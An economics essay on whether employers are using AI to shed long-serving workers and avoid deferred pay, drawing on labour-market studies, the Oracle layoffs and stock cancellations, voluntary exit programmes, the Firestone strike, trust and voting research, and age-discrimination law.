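AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the company had built almost every other part of its business around telephone operators, and had to adapt those parts before it could replace the operators. Firms may have similar trouble fitting AI into their work, but AI could spread much faster because they can add it to office work without rewiring a city or giving every customer a new telephone.

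Speed matters because firms can make slow cuts by not replacing people who leave. This works less well where people expect long careers. If 5% of staff leave each year, a three-year hiring freeze shrinks the workforce by only 14%, compared with 78% at the operators' turnover rate. A firm that wants to cut faster has to dismiss people or pay them to go, and many of them will have large deferred balances.

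AI also affects better-paid work. Most telephone operators were young women who stayed only a few years, and the dockworkers did manual work for hourly pay. AI can do part of the work of managers and professionals. Firms tend to defer these workers' pay because their output is hard to monitor. In the sales company Kotlikoff studied, managers had the widest gap between pay and output.

AI can affect many kinds of work at once, whereas dial telephones replaced one task. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that it could also affect a much larger share of all jobs, although they expect most occupations to change less abruptly than telephone operation did in each city. After cities switched to dial, young women who would once have become operators could find office jobs because other employers were hiring. But in cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened demand,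 the job losses tended to outweigh the new work.

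## Are firms now using AI to shed long-serving workers?

Older workers in jobs exposed to AI have been slightly more likely to stop working since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At least one large technology company has also laid off long-serving staff and cancelled shares that were about to vest. But the data don't show that employers in general are using AI to get rid of workers they owe deferred pay, and in some of the largest layoffs it isn't clear that AI has taken over the work.

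### What AI can replace

By December 2026, AI agents could finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but still needed people to direct them. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute.

But a firm can cut staff without replacing anyone's whole job. If 12% of changes now take no staff time and the other 88% take half as long as before, the firm could do the same work with 44% of its staff. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 workers, that would leave 44, and breaking promises became profitable once the firm needed fewer than about 67. The firm would keep more people if it used the faster coding to produce more software.

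Directing an AI system takes judgement, which may favour experienced staff. Pizzinelli and Tavares, in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, divide jobs exposed to AI into those where it is likely to help the worker, such as judge or lawyer, and those where it is more likely to replace the worker, such as telemarketer or legal assistant. American graduates tend to move from the second group to the first as they get older. But many older people work in jobs in the second group. Those who lose these jobs are less likely than younger workers to change occupation or move house, and they tend to stay unemployed longer.

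### Older workers who stopped working

The most direct evidence on older workers comes from Sanzenbacher's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (2026). He used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the American unemployment rate. Interviewers question people for four months and again in the same four months a year later, so he could check whether workers aged 55 and over still had a job after a year. His sample covers 2014 to 2026 but excludes the worst of the pandemic and the year before ChatGPT's launch.

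Sanzenbacher scored each worker's occupation from 0 to 100 for AI exposure, meaning how well AI can perform its tasks. One standard deviation is 18 points. He then estimated how the link between exposure and leaving work changed after the launch, controlling for education, pay and other characteristics.

Before ChatGPT's launch, workers whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher were 0.55 percentage points less likely to stop working within a year, probably because exposed jobs tend to be less physical and better paid. After the launch, their chance of stopping rose by 0.50 points relative to other workers, which almost closed that gap. Moves into unemployment rose by 0.28 points, while the share of people who said they had retired hardly changed. The survey counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so this suggests that many of the extra leavers had not chosen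 to stop.

Sanzenbacher also predicted what the change meant for particular jobs:

| Occupation | Chance of stopping work within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

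Programmers are still less likely than painters to stop working, but their risk has risen by more than a quarter. If these rates applied every year, a 55-year-old programmer's chance of working without a break until 65 would fall from about 40% to 31%.

The effect on deferred pay would be modest. The worker in the running example has $200,000 still to collect ten years before he retires. If he faced an extra 2.4% chance each year of dismissal without compensation, equal to the full increase in departures among programmers, the expected value of that money would fall to about $175,000. The loss would be smaller if some of the extra leavers had gone by choice or received severance.

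These estimates are early and imprecise. Sanzenbacher counts results as significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. He warns that cuts to federal research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would exaggerate AI's effect. He also warns that hiring by AI start-ups may be hiding some of the effect. He measures exposure to AI rather than actual use, so the exposed group includes people whose employers have never used it.

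The study also does not show whether firms broke promises to workers. It has no information on tenure, pensions or severance, so it treats a 60-year-old with thirty years' service the same as one who joined last year. And it misses anyone who lost a long-held job but found a worse one before the second interview.

Some people leave because they don't want to work with AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *More tech workers are retiring early*, interviewed Jennifer Kerns, a 60-year-old program manager who retired in March from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. Kerns was already planning to retire, and said she believed she could learn to use AI but that it offended her. She may have given up some late-career pay, but she retired by choice, and her employer did not break the bargain by dismissing her.

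### Why the number of senior jobs has held up

Other researchers have found no comparable decline among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap for 22- to 25-year-olds but no similar gap for experienced workers, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that promotions rose at firms adopting AI. These findings are compatible with Sanzenbacher's, because an increase of half a percentage point in yearly exits would be hard to see in total employment, especially if it affects only people over 55.

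Employers may also be replacing the senior workers who leave. If a firm dismissed a 60-year-old on $120,000 and hired an experienced 45-year-old at the market rate of $100,000, it would have as many senior staff as before but would have broken its bargain with the older worker. Stable senior employment is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't made experience worthless, but weaker evidence that firms are keeping their promises.

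### How displaced workers have fared

A worker who loses a job before collecting all his deferred pay is even worse off if he can't find similar work. In October 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei used a government survey to study more than 15,000 workers who lost jobs involuntarily between 2016 and 2025. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

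Workers aged 35 and over from exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger ones took about three weeks longer. For someone on $120,000, five weeks' pay is about $11,500, much less than the deferred pay that a long-serving worker could lose. A permanent pay cut would cost more than the delay. In Goldman's earlier research on job losses since 1979, the earnings of workers displaced by technology grew more slowly for years afterwards, and people who had spent less time in the lost job did better.

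Mei attributes that difference to skills becoming harder to transfer after many years in one occupation. Lost seniority pay would produce the same pattern, and these data can't separate the two. Goldman also classifies people by the job they lost rather than why they lost it, so some of the people it counts as displaced by AI may have worked for firms that closed or lost customers.

Government figures for all displaced workers show a similar age difference. They cover people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it. By January 2026, 72.9% of the 25- to 54-year-olds were working again, compared with 57.3% of the 55- to 64-year-olds. About 49% of those who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. AI can't explain most of that fall, because few employers blamed it for layoffs in those years.

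### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

The usual count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That brought the AI total for the first eleven months of the year to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same period of 2025.

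Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since Challenger began tracking it separately in 2023, but only about 72,000 of those cuts came from 2023 to 2025. By the government's count, 7.4 million Americans lost their jobs in those three years. The two sources define job losses differently, but AI-attributed cuts were probably about 1% of the total. The share is likely to be higher in 2026.

A few large announcements can change the monthly figure a great deal. Employers blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October, and the roughly sixteenfold rise in November does not mean that AI became that much more capable. But Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, noted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced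 cuts for all reasons from January to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier, though cuts at technology companies rose by 16%.

Firms can also make announced cuts by not replacing workers who leave, rather than by dismissing people. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. If 7% of those workers left each year and the company replaced none, the workforce would shrink by about 25% in four years. Unlike dismissed workers, those who stayed could then collect their late-career pay.

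### Is AI the real reason?

Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in April 2026 that business leaders were making AI "the scapegoat", according to CXM's *Oracle Rejects Laid-Off Workers' Petition*. Benioff has an interest in the argument because his company sells AI agents. But a chief executive may well prefer announcing a new technology to admitting that the company hired too many people or lost customers.

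One way to check an employer's claim about AI is to ask what work the system will do. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast advise employers to name the work that AI changes. Staff can't test the claim if their employer mentions only "efficiency". Procter & Gamble has at least identified a part of its business and a date.

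A company may also lay off workers to pay for expensive AI data centres, even if AI does none of their work. The Stack describes an unresolved dispute over how much technology companies' layoffs are due to automation and how much to the need for cash to fund AI.

This distinction affects how much of the saving could come from avoiding deferred pay. When a firm dismisses people to pay for data centres, their work is still worth as much as before, so the case is closer to TWA under Carl Icahn than to one in which AI has taken over the job.

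If a firm dismissed people because of AI and then filled the same jobs at lower pay, that would be stronger evidence of a broken promise. The research firm Forrester reported that 55% of employers regretted laying people off for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring offshore or at much lower wages. That is a forecast, and nobody has yet counted how many jobs have come back or compared the new wages with the old ones. Even if the new wages are lower, deferred pay might not account for the whole difference, because wages in another country may be lower for everyone.

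### Oracle's unvested shares

The software company Oracle is the clearest recent case of workers losing pay they had expected. On 31 March 2026 it began layoffs that press reports put at 20,000 to 30,000 people. Business Today's *'Today is your last working day'* (2026) cites a company filing that shows Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000, or 13%, in the year to the end of May. Another round of layoffs followed in September.

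Oracle owed these workers their wages, any commissions already earned and any shares that had vested. Many also expected shares from restricted stock units that had not yet vested, but Oracle cancelled those units. According to NDTV, workers who promised not to sue received four weeks' base salary for their first year of service and one week for each further year, up to 26 weeks.

Chow (2026), in TIME's *Everyone's a Line on a Spreadsheet*, describes a technical writer with service across three decades who lost units worth $300,000. Oracle had given her the units instead of bonuses for high performance scores, so she had a strong claim to have already earned them. The year before, Oracle had also asked her team to document its work so the company could train its AI systems. Cullen and colleagues' model predicts that workers will come to regret this kind of contribution.

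A software manager told Chow that he was four months from receiving stock worth $1 million, and that stock made up 70% of his pay. If he was earning that stock over a year, he had already worked eight of the twelve months, so about $667,000 of it would be pay for past work. Some of the value could have come from a rise in the share price since the grant. Oracle based severance on salary alone, so even the maximum of 26 weeks would have replaced about 15% of his total annual pay.

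In their *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle*, the laid-off workers wrote that managers had told them to treat shares as part of their pay, "in lieu of promotion and pay raise". If so, the shares were deferred compensation as well as a reason to stay. The workers asked Oracle to release shares due to vest within six months, or to pay the portion that matched the time they had already worked. They also asked for at least 16 weeks' severance plus two weeks per year of service. Oracle replied that it would not negotiate with them as a group.

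Many former employees believe that Oracle chose older staff for layoffs because they earned more and held more unvested shares. Oracle has not confirmed this. Former employees and a worker advocacy group surveyed 272 of those laid off, of whom 62% were over 40 and 22% had more than fifteen years' service. These percentages can't show whether Oracle targeted older or long-serving staff without the same figures for its whole workforce, and the people who replied may not be typical of those laid off.

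In the same survey, 27% said they had shares due to vest within 90 days, which they lost when they were laid off. If every employee had one vesting date a year, spread evenly over the calendar, about 25% would have one in any 90-day period, so the figure doesn't show that Oracle timed the layoffs to cancel shares.

AI's role in the layoffs is also unclear. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told a company conference that AI models were writing its code. But a laid-off senior manager of software development told Chow that senior engineers had to spend time fixing faulty code that juniors had produced with AI. ThePrint reports that Oracle has not explicitly linked the cuts to AI replacing workers. In January, analysts at TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs could free $8 billion to $10 billion for data centres. On this evidence, the need for cash explains the layoffs at least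 as well as AI substitution does.

### Voluntary exits at Google and Microsoft

In 2025 Google began offering some American staff money to leave voluntarily, and since June 2026 it has extended the programme to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Swiss terms, which Reuters obtained from three people familiar with them. Leavers received one month's pay for each year worked, up to a year's pay. The offer excluded DeepMind. At least four people signed up in one team of about 50.

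Google's contracts with its Swiss staff entitled them to pay and notice. Employees who left gave up the future salary and any unvested shares they could have expected by staying, and accepted up to a year's pay instead. This is close to the severance pay that Lazear recommended, and such an agreement is not a breach if the employee can safely refuse it.

Workers who refuse an exit offer may still lose their jobs. Google has at least once followed a round of exit offers with job cuts in the same division. Suppose a worker has $200,000 of deferred pay still to come and could earn the market rate elsewhere. If he were sure of keeping his job, he would refuse $120,000 to leave. But if he thought there was more than a 40% chance that Google would otherwise dismiss him with nothing, he would do better to accept. So even a formally voluntary exit can leave a worker with less than he expected.

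Google still has good reasons to protect its reputation. Its parent company's total headcount has kept growing in recent years, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌自愿离职计划扩大至五国，未覆盖Cloud和DeepMind* (2026), so Google still needs recruits who trust it. It wants to expand in AI and cloud computing, and seems to be using the voluntary exits to move money and jobs there.

Microsoft made a larger offer in October, allowing 27% of its worldwide staff to apply to leave at the end of December (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) sets out who can apply. The company says it wants to put the right people in the right places rather than cut headcount, and outside economists largely agree, according to *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026). The package matches Microsoft's standard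 severance, so an employee who wants to stay loses little by refusing, provided the company doesn't reduce its severance terms later.

An earlier Microsoft programme came closer to paying what long-serving staff expected. It offered people who retired voluntarily between 8 and 39 weeks' base pay, up to five years of health cover and faster vesting of their shares. The faster vesting contrasts most clearly with Oracle, because it pays out shares that Microsoft could have cancelled.

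Applying different companies' severance formulas to the worker in the running example shows how much of his deferred balance they might repay. He earns $80,000 a year for the first twenty years and $120,000 a year after that. The Meta terms are the ones CXM reported for the company's 2026 layoffs, and they match the minimum that Oracle's former staff asked for.

| Severance terms | After 20 years, with $400,000 owed | After 30 years, with $200,000 owed |
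|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $35,400 (9%) | $60,000 (30%) |
| Google in Switzerland | $80,000 (20%) | $120,000 (60%) |
| Meta | $86,200 (22%) | $175,400 (88%) |

These companies pay much of their deferred compensation in shares, so the percentages don't describe their actual staff. But they do show a problem with basing severance on length of service. Severance rises with each year worked, up to any cap, while the deferred balance peaks in mid-career and then falls. Terms that nearly repay a 55-year-old worker could therefore leave a 45-year-old with less than a quarter of what he is owed.

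### Early retirement in Japan

Seniority pay is more explicit at large Japanese companies, and courts there make it hard to dismiss regular employees. A company that wants fewer senior staff therefore usually asks for volunteers. In September 2025, for example, Mitsubishi Electric invited employees aged 53 and over with at least three years' service to retire early. It offered a special payment on top of the normal retirement allowance.

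In a round like this, the company owes the employee the retirement allowance earned so far. It also makes a special payment to compensate the employee for giving up the high late-career wage they expected to keep until the fixed retirement age. Japanese companies were running such rounds long before generative AI, so a new one isn't evidence of AI substitution unless the company also stops needing people to do the work.

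AI could make these packages more generous. Suppose a 55-year-old is ten years from retirement, earns $120,000 a year and could earn only $60,000 elsewhere. He would want at least $600,000 to leave. If the company had to replace him at the market rate of $100,000 a year, it would save only $200,000, too little to fund such a payment. If an AI system could do his job for $30,000 a year, the company would save $900,000, and any payment between $600,000 and $900,000 would leave both sides better off. An employer that could dismiss him freely would save the same amount without needing to share it with him.

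## Do broken pay promises damage trust and social stability?

When a firm dismisses a long-serving worker without paying what it owes him, his former colleagues may work less carefully, workers at other firms may start to distrust their own employers, and people who feel cheated may turn against the political system. Researchers have good evidence that people do worse work when they feel unfairly treated. They have also linked automation to voting, but those studies measure exposure to robots, not broken promises.

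### Defective tyres at Firestone

In January 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone asked its American union to accept 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30% lower pay for new recruits and two weeks' less holiday for senior workers. Workers at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, and at several other sites went on strike in July, and the company hired replacements. When the strikers offered to return in May 1995, the company took them back only gradually. It also froze their pension benefits and cut some wages by $5.34 an hour, to about $12. According to the union, returning strikers had to do the hardest jobs instead of the ones they had held for up to 30 years. The dispute ended in December 1996.

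In 2000 the company recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could suddenly come off. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) used records that became public after the recall to compare tyres by plant and date. Four years after production, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times more likely to have led to a damage or injury claim than tyres from other plants. After controlling for differences such as tyre age and Decatur's record in normal years, they still found about 4.4 times as many claims as expected. Decatur's tyres from those three years made up 9% of the main recalled size produced from 1991 to 1999, but about half of the failures.

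The timing of the defects and the company's own tests count against several other explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The design of Ford's cars, or the tyre pressure Ford recommended | Decatur's tyres from the dispute also did worse in Firestone's tests, which held speed, load and pressure constant |
| Untrained replacement workers | Defects were already high in early 1994, before any replacements arrived, and peaked again while strikers were returning |
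| Longer shifts | Defects rose before the 12-hour shifts began and fell after the settlement, although the shifts stayed (without the rotation) |
| An old plant | In other years, Decatur's tyres did not have significantly more claims than those from other plants |

Krueger and Mas concluded that the dispute was a major cause of the defects. They warned against generalising from one firm, which they could study in such detail only because its tyres had failed so badly. The company also did much more than break a promise about pay, since it made strikers work beside their replacements. But the number of defective tyres was already unusually high in early 1994, when the company had only asked for concessions.

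Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects killed more than 40 people, according to NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*. In the four months after the recall, the company's market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion. Saving $5.34 an hour on all 4,200 strikers would have gained the company about $45 million a year, so the fall equaled about 200 years of savings. The dispute caused only part of that fall, but the example suggests that a firm can lose far more from resentful staff than it saves on their pay. The loss came six years after the company made its demands, so the risk may do little to deter a manager focused on this year's costs.

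### Police officers who lost pay claims

*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) had many more cases and a cleaner comparison. Between 1978 and 1996, when a New Jersey town and its police union could not agree on pay, an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. Before the rulings, towns where the police won looked much like towns where they lost, so later differences were probably due to the rulings.

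Across 383 pay arbitration cases, police who won later solved 12% more crimes per resident than police who lost. Part of this gap came from better work by the winners. Monthly crimes solved rose by about 6 per 100,000 residents after a win and fell by about 10 after a loss. Officers worked just as hard on murders and rapes either way, but those who lost solved fewer assaults, robberies and property crimes. Reported crime was also about 5.5% higher after a loss, although that estimate is imprecise.

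These officers had lost very little money. On average, they had asked for a raise of 7.9% and received 6.4%, a difference of about $1,400 a year on a salary of $100,000. That hardly changes what an officer would lose if he were fired, so the no-shirk condition can't explain much of the drop in effort. Disappointment is a better explanation, because performance fell further when the award was further below the union's request.

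Nobody had promised the officers the higher raise. The worker in the running example has a much stronger claim to his $400,000, so he would probably feel more aggrieved if he lost it. But once the firm has dismissed him, it depends only on his colleagues' effort, and Mas did not study how people react to someone else's loss. Those colleagues would also have less incentive to work if they doubted that they would receive their own deferred pay.

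### Do workers refuse later pay after layoffs?

A breach might also make a firm's remaining staff unwilling to accept more deferred pay. Outsiders can't easily see the terms of an implicit contract, so Simpson (1991), in *Do Employees Regard Wage Cuts and Layoffs as Opportunistic?*, looked for signs of distrust after firms cut jobs or wages. Simpson, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, reasoned that workers who no longer trusted their employer would prefer a defined-contribution plan to a defined-benefit pension.

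He followed large American companies that had defined-benefit plans in 1980. Among firms already cutting jobs, cutting a further 10% of the workforce made a firm 0.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a defined-contribution plan two years later. A further 10% cut in pay made a firm about 0.4 points more likely to drop its defined-benefit plan the next year, with or without a replacement. These are large increases, because only about 0.7% of firms switched in a typical year. But the layoff result is based on only 26 switches in 3,554 company-years of data, so a few unusual firms could have changed it substantially.

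The main weakness of Simpson's study is that the employer usually chooses the pension plan. A firm that is short of money may cut jobs first and pensions later, whether or not its workers trust it. Simpson controlled for changes in debt, but debt is only a rough measure of financial trouble. He also acknowledged that workers whose pay has fallen are more likely to leave, and that people who expect to leave have good reason to prefer a pension they can take with them. His results are therefore consistent with distrust but don't establish it.

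Simpson also tested whether a new owner can make cuts without losing workers' trust, as some accounts of takeovers imply. He found no evidence that companies that had bought others avoided the later switch in pensions, but these estimates were very imprecise.

Firms can't judge trust from resignations alone, because workers may stay after a broken promise but put in much less care and effort. As Patki found after pension freezes, older workers may stay because few other firms offer comparable jobs. Strikers at the Decatur plant also wanted their jobs back, yet the plant was producing some of its worst tyres as they returned.

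### Trust after losing a job

Laid-off workers may become less trusting and take that distrust to their next employer. *The redundancy trauma* (Laurence, 2015) used a British survey that followed the same people from age 33 in 1991 to age 50 in 2008. Those who had been made redundant were 5% less likely to trust other people at 50, and nearly 9% less likely if work was central to their identity. People who lost a job only before age 41 were just as distrustful at 50 as those who lost one later, so the effect seems to have lasted at least nine years, even for people who found new work.

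Government Executive's *Science Agrees* (2015) gives slightly lower estimates of 4.5% and 7%. In it, Laurence said that being laid off reduced trust much more than being fired, reaching the end of a contract or quitting. He thought this was because people see a layoff as unjust and outside their control. A broken promise could provoke the same feeling, but he had no information on whether the employers owed their workers anything.

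*Experiences matter* (Fairbrother, Mewes and colleagues, 2021) also found that job loss affected trust in the United States between 2006 and 2014, as did income and confidence in political institutions. But older workers may be less affected. Using Swiss data, *Scarred for Life?* (Mewes, 2021) found that a first spell of unemployment does the most lasting damage to trust in adolescence, less in a person's twenties and none after that. The damage was similar whether people had previously been working, studying or caring for family, which suggests that it comes from being unemployed rather than from anything an employer did.

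Mewes and Saaranen (2025), in *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, found that unemployment has lasting effects on social trust when it happens in youth, but not in mid-life. If this is right, a 50-year-old who loses $400,000 in deferred pay may trust other people as much as before, while a graduate who can't find a junior job because of AI may become less trusting for years, even though no firm has broken a promise to him.

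The British and Swiss results may differ because the Swiss survey measured trust repeatedly, while Laurence compared people's answers at 33 and 50, and other things may have changed their views in between. Differences between the countries may also contribute, since Mewes found that unemployment damages trust more in mainly Protestant regions and in places where unemployment is rare. The second pattern implies that each job loss would damage trust less if AI caused many at once.

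Even Laurence's larger estimate implies a small effect on society as a whole. He notes that about 2.7 million people in Britain were made redundant in the Great Recession, or roughly one worker in twelve. If the share who trust others fell by five percentage points among them and stayed the same among everyone else, it would fall by about 0.4 points among all workers.

The effect would be much larger if workers elsewhere also lost trust after seeing others mistreated, as Shleifer and Summers feared. None of these studies tests that, because they all follow people who lost work themselves. They also measure trust in other people generally, not in employers. Ippolito's claim that pension reversions made workers at other firms distrustful is plausible, but he supports it with a model rather than observations of those workers. A direct test might compare job offers before and after a large local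 employer breaks its promises, to see whether recruits at other firms ask for more of their pay up front.

The survey experiment by Cullen and colleagues comes closer, because some workers became more guarded after learning how firms can use monitoring data to train AI, even though their own employers had done nothing new.

### Robots and votes

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the job that someone similar would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do that job, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the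 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. This is a large effect relative to these parties' average support of about 5%. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found a smaller effect in the 2016 American presidential election. Their preferred estimate is that one extra robot per thousand workers raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points. This implies a gap of about 0.9 points between counties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the election, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before. Changing the winner of a close election is very different from destabilising a society, and even a small effect could have changed this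 result because Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one point.

Neither study can show whether voters were reacting to broken promises. Anelli and colleagues' measure is based on the job a person would probably have had in an earlier generation, so it can count a young man as highly exposed even if he has never worked in a factory. He has lost an opportunity, but no firm owes him deferred pay. Frey and colleagues measured exposure for whole local labour markets, so their results include voters whose own jobs were never at risk.

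Lost income and status could explain the results even if no pay promise was broken. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022), Stanig says that automation has made well-paid, stable manufacturing jobs harder to find. He suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why the reaction has favoured the right. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, the radical right mainly attracts people who fear becoming worse off, while those already in hardship tend to become apathetic. If the same is true of AI, employees who fear losing their deferred pay could affect politics more than those who have already lost it.

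### AI and political attitudes

Surveys about AI give a less consistent picture. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analysed answers from 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Respondents who thought AI was likely to replace them in their job were not significantly more likely to plan to vote for a populist or right-wing party. They were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many expected AI to create more work in their industry. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

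People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about AI's political effects. In Britain, they were also more likely to believe the political and economic system is "rigged". But Jacobs stresses that these are only correlations, and someone who already distrusts the system may be quicker to expect harm from AI.

Jacobs also asked how much guaranteed income people would need to leave their jobs. A fifth said they would stay even if they could get 120% of their salary without working. Many people value their work for its purpose or the company of colleagues, and repaying their whole deferred balance may not make up for losing these. Anger after an AI layoff is therefore weak evidence that the employer broke a promise about pay.

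Armin Granulo and colleagues have more direct evidence that fear of AI affects political attitudes. LMU Munich reports that they surveyed more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that the prevailing view in most countries was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. They ran the survey in April and May 2021, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, before ChatGPT appeared.

The researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,200 people in each country. Participants who imagined AI replacing workers expressed less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage with politics about AI. ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large", but an immediate reaction to an imagined future may not last. The participants had not lost anything, so people can lose some faith in democracy over AI before any employer has broken a promise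 to them.

### When workers turned to unions and Congress

Past pension losses mostly led to new laws and negotiations. The main political result of the Studebaker closure was ERISA, and Congress responded to the pension reversions of the 1980s with a tax. Some older workers challenged later pension conversions in court.

Workers at Firestone used bargaining to recover part of what they had lost. The December 1996 contract restored their pension benefits, gave every striker the right to return and raised pay to 35 cents an hour above its 1994 level. They still earned about $1 an hour less than workers at Goodyear, a rival, but the number of defective tyres from Decatur fell. This suggests that a settlement can restore some of workers' lost effort even after a bitter dispute.

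Pension losses may have had political effects that nobody measured. Frey and colleagues controlled for competition from Chinese imports and for the share of jobs that employers could move abroad, but not for lost pensions, so their results can't show whether places where many workers had lost pensions also swung towards Trump.

Frey and colleagues' history suggests that people's chances of finding other good work matter more to social stability than broken pay promises do. Telephone operators and longshoremen lost work to machines in twentieth-century America, but most workers could move into better-paid jobs as the economy grew. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, by contrast, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%. Power looms reduced hand-loom weavers' earnings to bare subsistence. Workers rioted against machines in Lancashire in 1779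 and again in the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813.

AI is more likely to cause unrest if it leaves many people without comparable work, whether or not their employers keep their promises. Broken promises could make those people angrier, but their losses may be hard to turn into a political cause. Studebaker's workers could use their pension formula to show how much of their money was missing, while someone who loses a likely promotion or ten years of seniority pay has no such figure.

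## What safeguards could make the promise hold?

A firm's need for trust protects workers only while the need lasts. A law or written contract could protect them longer by giving them a claim that a court would enforce. Age-discrimination law already provides some of this protection, and economists have tried to measure how it affects deferred pay. Firms could also vest pay sooner, promise severance, place money with a third party, or stop deferring pay.

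### Age-discrimination law

The main American law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, took effect in 1968. It barred employers from discriminating against workers aged 40 to 65 but let them require retirement at 65. Congress raised that age to 70 in 1978 and abolished mandatory retirement for nearly all jobs in 1986.

Lazear warned in 1979 that a ban on mandatory retirement would give older workers a small, one-time gain but cause a larger, lasting loss for all later workers and firms. He thought firms would be reluctant to offer new recruits deferred pay without a set end date for their employment.

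Neumark and Stock thought the law could have the opposite effect, because a firm that can't use age to decide whom to lay off has to dismiss profitable younger workers along with older ones. Firms could still pay people to retire at a particular age, so they kept some control over when employment ended.

Neumark and Stock compared states that passed such laws early with states that did not, using census data from 1940 to 1980 on white men in full-time private jobs. They focused on men who were under 25 when a law arrived, because men already in mid-career had made their bargains under the old rules. The younger men's pay was 7.3% lower at 18, but it rose by an extra 0.85 percentage points for each year of age, on top of a typical rise of about 3%. On these figures, they would earn less than other men until about age 27 and more after that.

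The steeper pay fits the argument, and the self-employed, who have no employer to trust, showed no such change. But the evidence on men over 44 comes from only two states, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and the census did not record how long workers had been with their employers.

Frederiksen and Manchester (2019), in *Responding to Regulation*, add that cause and effect could run the other way. States where many workers had deferred pay may have passed these laws because older workers there had more to protect and lobbied harder. Their own study used the records of managers at one American financial firm from 1970 to 1988. Before the 1978 amendment, nobody stayed past 65. Afterwards some did, and the firm changed how it paid everyone:

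| | Before the amendment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra salary for each year of age | 1.5% | 1.05% |
| Managers leaving each year | 7% | 11% |
| Bonuses in the pay records | None | About a quarter of managers, from 1981 |

Performance ratings also came to matter more for raises. The slope of pay against age had been getting steeper until 1978, so its later fall didn't continue an old trend. But there was no comparison firm, the number of managers roughly doubled, and the period included two recessions.

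A third test is harder to interpret. *Have Lazear-Style Implicit Contracts Disappeared?* (Balan 2003), a preliminary draft, followed American men from 1981 to 1992. If firms had stopped offering the bargain to recruits, the reward for staying with one employer should have shrunk mainly for less experienced men. It did, and there was no decline by about 23 years' experience. The decline should also have been larger in white-collar jobs, where effort is harder to monitor, but it was larger in other jobs and statistically significant only there. New technology that made firm-specific skills less valuable could explain the main result equally well.

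The studies may conflict less than they seem, because they covered different rules. Neumark and Stock mostly measured the effects of early state laws, few of which explicitly banned mandatory retirement, while Frederiksen and Manchester measured what happened when a firm lost its mandatory retirement date. Deferred pay may work best under a rule that forbids selecting workers by age but lets firms and workers agree on a retirement date, which is roughly what federal law did between 1968 and 1978.

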